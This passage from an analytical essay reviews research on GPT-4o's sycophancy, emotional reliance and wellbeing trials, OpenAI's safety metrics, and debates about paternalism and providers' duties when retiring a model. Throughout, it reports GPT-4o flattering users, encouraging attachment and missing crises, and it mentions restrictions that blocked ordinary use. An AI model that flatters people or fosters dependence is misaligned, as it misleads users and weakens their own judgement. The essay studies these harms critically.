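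In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave 804 people written replies to an imaginary quarrel, and varied separately whether the reply agreed with them and whether it sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Agreement affected people's judgement in the same way as before, and warmth made no significant difference. If this holds more widely, a provider could remove the harmful part of GPT-4o's manner and keep the friendliness that people missed. This may be harder to do in training than in theory. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, cite earlier work by three of them which found that training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic.

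Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do after one conversation, but did not check who later apologised. To look for lasting effects, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, on topics the researchers chose because easy approval could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o from November 2024, with different instructions. The trial is especially relevant because a provider deciding on a safety change is also choosing between a more and a less flattering version of one model.

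The flattering version did some harm, though less than its critics might expect. Only one of the trial's four main outcomes differed clearly from the neutral group's. People with the flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They felt no less understood by other people, showed no less intellectual humility, and did not rate themselves any higher relative to the average person. On a secondary measure, they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and their emotional wellbeing was no different.

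A gap of 0.19 on a seven-point scale is small for any one person, but it appeared after only three weeks, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that it could matter across hundreds of millions of users. Nobody knows whether it would grow, level off or fade over a year. Their flattering chatbot was instructed to flatter, so the trial may overstate the effect GPT-4o had without such instructions.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Providers sometimes offer a choice of personality to users who dislike a change, and this result suggests that many would choose a flattering one.

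### A month with a chatbot

The best-known trial of GPT-4o, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, lasted a little longer. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to type to the chatbot or to talk with it in either a neutral or a more expressive chatbot voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

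In an early version of the paper, voice conversations had small advantages after adjusting for how long people had chatted. In the revised version, the researchers report no significant effect from either voice or topic. But people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less.

This does not prove that heavy use is harmful, because the researchers did not assign anyone to be a heavy user. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose marriage broke down in the second week could have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in average loneliness over the month could have come from the season. The average participant chatted for 5.3 minutes a day, far less than the people in Moore's logs, some of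 whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few months.

That difference in scale probably matters. In the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated checks on over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. A trial that recruits from the general public will include few of these users, so it can find almost no average effect even if that small group does badly.

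Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested emotional reliance more directly. They adjusted the internal workings of Meta's Llama 3.1 to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to openly seeking a friendship. They had 2,028 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, the friendship-seeking versions made people about 6 points sadder at the end of conversations than the cold ones did, and about 6 points keener on having an AI companion in future. The friendship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

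Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who enjoyed the chatbot less as the month went on but were increasingly sad to leave it, which they regard as an early sign of dependency. For every 23 people who got a friendship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters, it was one more for every 11. The pattern is a combination of ratings, not a diagnosis, and the people who showed it may have been well.

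One result from Kirk and colleagues is encouraging for providers that want to make a model less friendly. In the first session, people rated the friendship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people liked the cold versions more than they had at first. A replacement that seems unfriendly in its first week may seem less so after a month, although Kirk's participants had not just lost a companion they were fond of. The most appealing versions were moderately friendly, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were close to that level.

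Whether chatbots draw people away from human company is still uncertain. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of companion chatbots twice and links heavier use to lower wellbeing and less time with people in person. But the estimated effect on wellbeing that ran through time with people was only −0.02, compared with −0.11 for the rest, so reduced company explained little of the link between use and wellbeing. The survey followed only people who kept using their chatbots, and those who stopped may have been different. These results and Ibrahim's finding that flattered users saw others as often as before suggest that withdrawal is the least well supported of the harms, at least over weeks and for ordinary users.

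### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI can see what independent researchers usually cannot, which is how people use ChatGPT when nobody has recruited them. When OpenAI described its October 2025 update to GPT-5, it estimated how many users have sensitive conversations and how much better the new version handled them:

| Kind of conversation | Share of weekly users | Undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated score, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
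|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% fewer (677 answers) | 27% to 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% fewer (630 answers) | 77% to 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% fewer (507 answers) | 50% to 97% |

At a billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people. The percentage is uncertain because rare cases are hard to count. Suppose 0.1% of users are over-attached, and a detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would report about 0.18%, and more than half of the people it flagged would not be over-attached. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

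The improvements in the table come from deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI built the automated tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Testing on hard cases is sensible, since a model that already gets everything right has no room to improve. But the scores are a poor guide to ordinary chats, and they favour the newer model, because tests built around the old version's weaknesses reward any version trained to fix them and miss new weaknesses that the training introduced.

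The clinicians' scores and the automated scores should not be combined, because the clinicians compared the October version with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians also seem to have been stricter, or to have had harder cases. If they had rejected only 3% of the new model's answers on emotional reliance, as its automated score of 97% would imply, a 42% reduction would mean they had rejected about 5% of GPT-4o's. That would make GPT-4o far better than the August GPT-5, which failed half of the automated test, and contradict OpenAI's account of the two models. So the clinicians probably still found the new model's answers inadequate much more often than the 97% score suggests. OpenAI did not publish the rates behind the 42%.

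Clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. Two clinicians guessing at random would agree 50% of the time if they rejected about half of the answers, so this agreement is fair but not high. OpenAI says this is because experts sometimes disagree about what the best response looks like. That is easy to believe for emotional reliance, which has no established clinical definition. When a lonely user says that they prefer ChatGPT to people, one psychologist may think that a reminder to see friends is good care, while another may think it sounds like a rejection, as some users do when they call such replies cold.

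All of these figures describe the model's replies, not what happened to the people who received them. OpenAI reported that poor replies on emotional reliance had also fallen by about 80% in real use, which is better evidence than a test but has the same limit. Someone who got the approved answer may have phoned a friend, or may have closed the app and cried. According to OpenAI, the rate of false answers on a set of short factual questions rose from 49% to 52% with the update, though it did not say whether the safety training was responsible.

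In May 2026, OpenAI announced a further update for dangers that become clear only gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about worrying things a user said earlier. ChatGPT consults them for a limited time if a serious risk arises. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% on suicide and self-harm and by 16% on harm to others. When the danger signs were spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting levels for these improvements or a new figure for emotional reliance.

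In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with the summaries and answers written without them, so this protection does not appear to have made the model noticeably worse for most people. This suggests that a safety change aimed narrowly at moments of danger can conflict only slightly with users' wish to keep the model as it was.

### Whether the newer models had less empathy

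The people who campaigned for GPT-4o often said that its successors had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, put this to a test. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, eight on mental health and six of the kind people have with a companion, each with ten messages from the user. They included a widening depression, a teenager looking for an AI friend and a user who tries to extract unsafe medical advice through guilt. Keeman and Keeman ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, with o4-mini and with GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies. A language model then scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities. These are the averages for three of them:

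| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but those on the other two measures were. GPT-4o also did worse at some points than its averages suggest. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm was in acute distress, and GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In another, a lonely retired person was growing dependent on the chatbot. By the eighth reply, GPT-4o's score had dropped from 10 to 4, while GPT-5-mini's had barely changed.

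GPT-4o was better than GPT-5-mini at avoiding unsafe advice. With a user who had panic attacks, it scored 9.68 on this measure and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. A person who trusted GPT-4o because it told them to ask their doctor would have had some reason to prefer it. On this evidence, the newer model removed some dangers and added others, although Keeman and Keeman gave the most weight to recognising a crisis because missing one is the worst mistake.

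Keeman and Keeman suggest that people missed GPT-4o because it was erratic. Its scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's, and people may remember a few strikingly understanding replies and never notice the crises it overlooked. The study did not test this guess and involved no users. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied more than either, though hardly anyone campaigned to save o4-mini. They reply that ordinary ChatGPT users rarely encountered o4-mini.

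There are several reasons not to lean heavily on these results:

- The judge was a language model, and no human experts scored the same replies. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which superficial features such as an apologetic tone changed how language models judged safety.
- The scoring product, EmpathyC, belongs to a company that Michael Keeman founded. The authors disclose this, and say that they have no financial relationship with OpenAI.
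- GPT-5-mini was a smaller version of GPT-5. Subscribers who lost GPT-4o in February 2026 moved to newer and larger models, which may have been better or worse company. The GPT-4o that the authors reached through OpenAI's API may also have differed from the one in ChatGPT.
- The user's messages were the same whatever the chatbot replied, so a cold answer could not make anyone stop confiding.
- Five runs of one conversation are not five separate pieces of evidence. Treating them as if they were makes the differences look more certain than they are.

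Even if the scores are right, they don't show that users were wrong about what they had lost. The empathy score measures how well a reply recognises and reflects a person's feelings, and all three models scored close to the top of the scale. It was not designed to measure humour, playfulness or a familiar way of talking, so users could lose these without any change in the score. The study is stronger evidence that GPT-4o missed crises than that users lost no warmth.

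### What GPT-4o did for people

A fair account of the harm weighs it against the good that the same model did. Testimony like the popular Reddit post about anxiety and depression comes from people with a reason to speak up. Phang and colleagues have broader evidence from a survey that 4,076 users answered on ChatGPT's website in November 2024, when GPT-4o was the default model. About two-fifths of them were among the heaviest users of its voice mode. Both they and the other respondents reported that ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations, and only a minority thought of it as a friend. People chose whether to answer, so the survey probably overrepresents those who liked the product.

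In Ibrahim's trials, people rated the flattering GPT-4o higher for emotional support than the neutral one, and felt better after talking to it. That relief has some value, even though it had no measurable effect on their wellbeing after three weeks. Studies of other chatbots are more encouraging. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, cites two in which talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Moore and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. These results may not apply to GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not design as a treatment, but they make it plausible that it helped some users too.

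Preventing suicides would be the model's most important benefit, but it is also the hardest to measure. Many users show signs of suicidal planning each week, and talking to a chatbot might prevent some deaths and, according to the lawsuits against OpenAI, contribute to others. The prevented deaths are harder to count because there is no public record when someone talks to GPT-4o and decides to go on living, whereas a death it contributes to may lead to a court case.

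A study that tracked people's lives before and after they lost GPT-4o, and compared them with similar people who kept it, would settle most of this, but nobody appears to have published one. OpenAI could have run one in August 2025, when paying users got the model back within days and everyone else did not. People who pay differ from people who don't, but following each person's change over time would have removed much of that difference. OpenAI could also have asked some of the users in its A/B tests, a few months later, whether they were sleeping, working and seeing their friends.

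## Whether an attachment the model encouraged should count

Since nobody seems to have measured how people fared after losing GPT-4o, the main evidence of what it was worth to them is that they wanted it back. One objection is that this evidence is worthless. People want a flattering chatbot because it has flattered them, and a casino could equally point out that its regulars are fond of the slot machines. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

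1. The provider trained the model partly on users' approval.
2. That training caused users to become attached to the model.
3. A preference formed in this way does not show what is good for the person.
4. The provider may therefore set the preference aside.

### How much of the attachment flattery explains

OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on approval. Its usual post-training rewards answers that users like, and the April 2025 update added their thumbs-up ratings. Georgetown Law warns that a model can learn to exploit quirks in the people who judge its answers, so that the answers look better without being better.

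OpenAI also had a commercial reason to welcome attachment. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025), published three days before it first removed GPT-4o, the company said it did not aim to hold people's attention. But it did look at whether they came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. That measure doesn't distinguish someone who returns every evening because the chatbot solves problems from someone who returns because it always agrees.

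But people also approve of answers that are correct, patient or funny, so training on approval strengthens good qualities along with flattery. OpenAI also used it to train its newer models. If such training discredits users' wish to keep GPT-4o, it casts some doubt on their wish to use GPT-5.2, and OpenAI cited users' move to GPT-5.2 as a reason for retiring GPT-4o. OpenAI could reply that the newer models flatter less, but that is a difference of degree. A provider can't fairly count the preferences that suit its plans and dismiss the rest as products of training.

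Some of GPT-4o's charm may have been accidental. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* cites an OpenAI developer who said that random factors change a model's personality with every training run, so the company could not reproduce GPT-4o's character.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments showed that flattery draws people in, but about 45% of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' blind comparison did not choose the flattering chatbot. Some of GPT-4o's defenders, such as the business owner in Lai's sample, mainly wanted a tool that worked. Flattery probably explains most of the attachment for some users and little of it for others, and a signature on a petition does not show which kind of user signed.

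### When a cause discredits a preference

Economists have had a version of this dispute. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that if producers create the wants that their goods satisfy, satisfying those wants is not much of an achievement. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that, beyond basic wants such as food and shelter, people learn nearly all their wants from others. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, but that does not make novels worthless.

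Hayek's reply applies to attachments as well. People love the parents who happened to raise them and make friends with whoever sat beside them at school. They did not choose these circumstances, but few people think these attachments count for less as a result. So the fact that training caused an attachment is a reason to discount it only if there was something wrong with how training caused it.

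Manipulation would be one such fault. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it in *Online Manipulation* (2019) as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Flattery fits this description fairly well, since it exploits the wish for approval and works best when people don't notice it. If a man loves his chatbot because it called his weak first novel brilliant, his preference rests on a false belief. Nobody at OpenAI set out to deceive him, which affects how much the company is to blame, but the praise is just as misleading.

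The philosopher John Christman proposed a test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that, roughly, counts a desire as a person's own if they would not resist the way it developed once they paid attention to it. The man with the novel might fail, because he might lose interest on learning that the chatbot praises everybody's novels. Many Keep4o campaigners would probably pass, since they were still campaigning more than a year after OpenAI publicly admitted the flattery in April 2025. But passing means less if the user thought the question through with the flattering chatbot, and knowing how a habit arose does not always weaken it, just as many gamblers know the odds and still gamble.

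Altman suggested a different test after GPT-5's launch in August 2025, in a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *Bluesky Thread*. He wrote that he would be proud if people were getting good advice and moving towards their own goals, even if they relied on ChatGPT a lot. It would be bad if the relationship nudged them, without their knowing, away from their longer-term wellbeing "(however they define it)", or if they wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt unable to. This is a better test than asking where the attachment came from, because it depends on how the person is doing by their own standards. But applying it requires the long-term evidence that OpenAI has not published.

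A preference can also be suspect because the person had no better option. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences, and a lonely man who says he prefers his chatbot to people may have one. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) describes them as preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that we would expect to change in better ones. This account supports improving the conditions, but taking away the chatbot would leave the man as lonely as before, with nobody to talk to.

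Even when a preference is thoroughly misguided, the provider can't simply ignore it. The man with the weak novel will still be unhappy to lose the chatbot. He is also an adult, and no one has the right to stop adults from smoking, marrying badly or making bad investments. The argument from manipulation shows at most that his wish is poor evidence of what is good for him. Overruling the wish for his own good is paternalism and needs a separate justification.

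### Four users

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may use power over adults against their will only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. In one of his examples, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought the official should warn the man and let him decide. He made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

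Joel Feinberg developed the distinction between soft and hard paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism allows others to interfere with a choice that endangers the person making it only if the choice is substantially involuntary, or briefly, to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism allows interference even if the person is competent, informed and free. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind. He also thought that voluntariness comes in degrees. Ignorance, pressure, manipulation and mental disorder reduce it, and a more dangerous and irreversible choice should be more voluntary before others stand back. Flattery therefore does not cancel an adult's right to choose, but its importance depends on how badly it has misled them and how much they could lose.

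A novelist might use GPT-4o to draft dialogue, including a scene in which a character plans suicide. She knows that the model flatters her, and she ignores its opinion of her prose. Taking the model away from her for her own good would be hard paternalism, and it is difficult to see how it would help her. OpenAI took the same view of a similar case in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), where it said that ChatGPT should not give suicide instructions by default but should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide.

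The second user is a lonely man who holds down a job, visits his sister on Sundays and talks to the chatbot most nights. Loneliness does not make his choices involuntary, but he may be mistaken about the chatbot if he believes it especially admires him. Soft paternalism would allow the provider to correct the mistake, for instance with a plain notice that the model tends to agree with everyone, and perhaps to pause and ask whether he is happy with how much he uses it. If he understands and wants to carry on, refusing him for his own sake would be hard paternalism. Refusing him would not be hard paternalism if he had said that he wanted to cut down and could not, because the provider would then be helping him do what he had chosen.

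Mill's exception for the delirious covers a man with delusions, such as the one who thought his neighbours were signalling with their porch light. But people can lose the ability to decide one thing and keep it for others. Although this man cannot judge whether the chatbot should confirm the signals, he can judge how he likes his appointments laid out. Soft paternalism therefore justifies changing the model's answers about the neighbours, but not taking away his planner.

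The last user is a 14-year-old girl who calls the chatbot her best friend. Neither Mill nor Feinberg would object to protecting her, and most people accept that adults may overrule children for their own good. OpenAI says it puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that in August 2026 the company began moving every user it could detect was under 18 to a version that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings for them.

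The girl's wishes still matter in other ways. She may be as upset as an adult when her AI friend turns formal, and she can understand an explanation. The restriction also has to protect her, or she loses the friend without being any safer. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which drew on more than 4,000 test prompts, found that the teen version reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. But testers who discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen parent-linked accounts triggered no alerts to parents. The institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for all children under 18.

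Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. Some things, such as wine, are bad for children but acceptable for adults, so the difference alone is not a scandal. But Elgan has a point about features that adults never asked for. A chatbot that starts hinting at feelings unprompted is different from a flirtatious one that an adult requested.

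### Restricting everyone to protect a few

A provider usually cannot tell which of these four people is typing. If it changes the model for all of them, it is asking the novelist to accept a loss for the sake of other people. That may not be paternalistic, because the provider is not acting for her good.

Societies often inconvenience many people to protect a few. In 1998 Britain limited the number of paracetamol tablets that shops could sell in one pack, because people were overdosing on whatever they had at home. Almost everyone who buys paracetamol wants it for something like a headache, and they now have to go to the shop more often. Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol*, estimated that there were 765 fewer deaths in England and Wales over about 11 years than earlier trends predicted. The limit did not require anyone to identify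 the people at risk in advance or to accuse other buyers of being suicidal.

The pack limit is easy to defend because it barely inconveniences buyers and has measurable benefits. Some chatbot changes are similar. OpenAI's safety summaries, for example, improved answers in dangerous conversations, apparently without making ordinary chats worse for most people. Retiring a model is more like taking paracetamol off the shelves, because everyone loses it entirely. The provider therefore needs much stronger evidence that retiring the model protects people, and needs to consider narrower measures first.

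Feinberg discussed the more extreme case of people agreeing to become slaves. He thought a state could reasonably refuse to enforce any such contract, without examining each one, because checking whether someone had really consented would be difficult and a mistake would be disastrous. The same reasoning could justify removing a model that was helping to cause deaths, but it is less convincing for a model that mostly makes people a little too sure of themselves.

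OpenAI's treatment of age shows how the burden can be shared. When OpenAI is unsure whether a user is an adult, it gives them the under-18 version, and in some cases or countries it may ask for identification. Adults it misjudges lose some freedom so that children are protected, but they can get it back by giving up some privacy. Safeguards against delusions offer no such remedy, because users cannot easily prove that their thinking is sound.

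### Complaints about paternalism and stigma

Some campaigners against OpenAI's router posted under the hashtag #StopAIPaternalism. They had reason to complain, because the router could override the choice of someone who was coping well. Others objected to how people talked about them. In August 2025 Altman wrote that most users can keep a clear line between reality and fiction but that "a small percentage cannot". TechRadar's *Sam Altman is 'uneasy' about the way people use ChatGPT* equated that small percentage with the vocal majority on ChatGPT's forums the week before. The column discusses a post titled "4o saved my life", but somebody can miss a chatbot that helped them without believing it is human.

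This kind of dismissal is hard to answer because it treats a user's objection to losing the model as a symptom, so a clearer objection only gives people more reason to ignore it. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads people to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Stigma could also make the underlying problem worse, since people who expect ridicule are less likely to tell a friend or a doctor how much they rely on a chatbot.

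Relationships with chatbots may be too common to treat as a sign of illness. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, cites a counselling firm's survey of 1,012 American adults in which nearly one in three reported at least one intimate or romantic relationship with an AI chatbot. That figure seems high, and a better sample might lower it considerably, but even a tenth of that rate would mean millions of people.

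The argument from manipulated preferences does not depend on anyone being ill. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were ordinary volunteers, and flattery still changed their judgement. A provider can therefore say it is removing a fault that affects nearly everyone, which is truer and kinder than saying it is protecting the vulnerable from themselves. Stigma is a good objection to how providers and commentators describe users, but not much of an objection to the change itself.

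Defenders of the provider can also question whether withdrawing a model is the kind of paternalism that worried Mill. He objected to society using power against people's will, and a company that stops offering a product doesn't force anyone to do anything. Users can go to a competitor. The company's staff have consciences too, and nobody would expect them to keep running a system they believed was helping to kill people.

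This is a strong reply to the charge of coercion, but a refusal can be paternalistic without being coercive, as Seana Shiffrin argued in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000). A woman who declines to help a friend put up shelves because she is busy is not being paternalistic. She is if she declines because she thinks the friend ought to learn to do it, since she is then putting her judgement of the friend's good in place of the friend's. On this view, retiring GPT-4o because few people used it was not paternalistic, but retiring it to protect those who did was, at least in part. OpenAI gave users only the first reason. Retiring a model to protect its users is still a milder form of paternalism than a legal ban, so it needs less justification.

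Routing is harder to describe as a refusal to sell, because subscribers were still paying for GPT-4o when some of their messages went to other models. A company may stop offering a model, but it should not quietly switch paying users to a different one when they seem sad.

### What OpenAI means by treating adults like adults

OpenAI's statements have moved back and forth between freedom and protection. In August 2025 Altman promised to treat adult users like adults, but added that this would sometimes include "pushing back on users", according to Geekflare's *Sam Altman Talks About AI as 'Life Coach'*. In September he explained that treating adults like adults meant extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. This leaves open whether harm to oneself counts, which is where Mill and a hard paternalist disagree.

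By October 2025, OpenAI was emphasizing users' freedom. Altman acknowledged that earlier restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" (quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT*), and said new tools would let OpenAI safely relax them in most cases. The company would allow erotica for verified adults from December, and a new version of ChatGPT would behave more like a friend if users wanted that. When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and would help users pursue their long-term goals without being paternalistic, but would treat people in a mental health crisis differently.

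OpenAI never released the adult version of ChatGPT. It postponed the release twice, saying in March 2026 that other work was a higher priority for more users but that it still believed in treating adults like adults (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*). Later that month it shelved the erotic feature indefinitely. Its wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed the feature, and its age checks misclassified about 12% of minors as adults (The Decoder, *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*). Investors doubted that the revenue was worth the damage to OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI said it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment (Inquirer, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026). In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported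 that there was still no launch date.

It is reasonable to require research on emotional attachment before a model is released, but OpenAI released GPT-4o without meeting that condition. It decided to study attachment before selling erotica to adults, when it had already sold them GPT-4o and many became attached to it.

OpenAI's latest position is in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and that care means attending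 to the circumstances of the people affected.

The two values could easily conflict over a lonely user, and the Spec gives some guidance. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email and help them think it over, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mill similarly advises warning the man at the risky bridge and then letting him choose.

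The Spec also distinguishes flattery from one-sidedness that a user has asked for. Users can tell the model to take a particular side, but it should not take one just because they seem to want it to. The woman who was furious with her sister could ask for the best case in her favour and get it. She would know that the answer was one-sided because she had asked for it to be, whereas GPT-4o's users usually did not know they were being flattered.

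Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI dropped passages about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity when it retired most of its guidance on style, and argues that they were more than style. People who missed GPT-4o's warmth might say the same of it. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, points out that an earlier version of the Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update of April 2025.

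Even a model that followed the Spec perfectly would not settle the dispute over GPT-4o, because the Spec governs what models do in conversation, not which models OpenAI offers. OpenAI tells its models not to act on private guesses about what people really want, but it has made no comparable promise about its own decisions to withdraw a model.

### When the provider encouraged the attachment

If the critics are right that OpenAI's training produced much of the attachment to GPT-4o, OpenAI is partly responsible for it. It would be strange if influencing its customers in this way reduced what the company owed them.

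A better comparison is with a doctor who has kept a patient on sleeping pills for too long. The doctor need not keep prescribing them just because the patient wants them, but should lower the dose gradually and help with the withdrawal, especially if the long prescription was the doctor's mistake. Similarly, users have a stronger claim to get help doing without the trait that misled them than to keep it. However, most people who liked GPT-4o were not dependent on it in any medical sense, and no researcher appears to have tested whether easing people off a chatbot works better than stopping at once.

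How much help a provider owes should depend on what it knew. Before April 2025 OpenAI could say it had not foreseen the attachment, though some of its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. It could no longer say this after the protests of August 2025, but it sold GPT-4o to subscribers for six more months, and in October it promised a chatbot that would act more like a friend. People who grew attached during those months, or grew more attached, can fairly say the company knew that users could become attached to the model.

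OpenAI could answer that it brought GPT-4o back because users begged for it, and that by then anybody could read about the model's flattery. Both points have some force. Adults who chose the model knowing its faults share responsibility for relying on it. But the company had said from the start that how long the model stayed would depend on usage, so it knew the return might not last. It could have used the six months to prepare people for that, for instance by telling subscribers which of GPT-4o's habits worried it and why.

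Mill defended people's right to drink, but he thought that sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness was a real evil that justified the state in restricting sellers. The same approach would suit chatbots. Lawmakers could limit how companies encourage attachment, or require them to look after the people they have encouraged, without deciding that anyone who loved GPT-4o was foolish or unwell.

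## What duties bind a provider that changes a model

A provider that has encouraged people to depend on its chatbot owes them something when it changes the chatbot, even if the change is wise. Users might reasonably ask for anything from a paragraph of explanation to a commitment never to change the model. The larger demands need better grounds because meeting them could keep a harmful model running.

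### Where the duties come from

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes promising something from merely raising expectations. Someone who has led others to count on something, even carelessly, must take reasonable steps to keep them from losing out as a result. A timely warning or compensation can be enough. Someone who has given an assurance must normally do what they said, unless the other person releases them or they have a special justification.

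OpenAI both made a promise about GPT-4o and encouraged people to rely on it. Altman promised plenty of notice, so the company owed people that notice. #Keep4o Community (2026), a case file that campaigners sent to OpenAI in May, reports that Altman also said on camera in late October 2025, "We have no plans to sunset 4o." He was stating a plan, not making a promise, but the remark encouraged people to keep relying on the model. When the plans changed, OpenAI therefore had to do more to limit those people's losses.

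A provider can also have duties to people it has promised nothing. Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that we have special responsibilities to people who are especially vulnerable to our actions. A village's only pharmacist may retire, but should first make sure that patients on daily medicine know where else to get it. A chatbot provider is in a similar position, and it has also earned money from its users' dependence. But this duty concerns users' welfare, so it can require a provider to change a model as well as to make the change easier for them.

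### Six duties, from weakest to strongest

| Duty | What it asks of the provider | Effect on a safety update |
|---|---|---|
| To explain | Say what changed and why | None |
| To give notice | Tell users before the change | Can delay it |
| To help users move | Return their records, suggest substitutes, offer support | Little, since most help can follow the change |
| To offer a choice | Let users decline the change | Can block it for those who decline |
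| To preserve the old model | Store it, or keep it running | None if stored, blocks it if kept running |
| Not to change the model | Leave it as it is | Blocks it for everyone |

The duty to explain a change is the easiest to justify. A provider owes people an explanation because the change affects them, whether or not they pay. The provider can leave out details that would help someone get around a safeguard, such as the phrases that trigger it.

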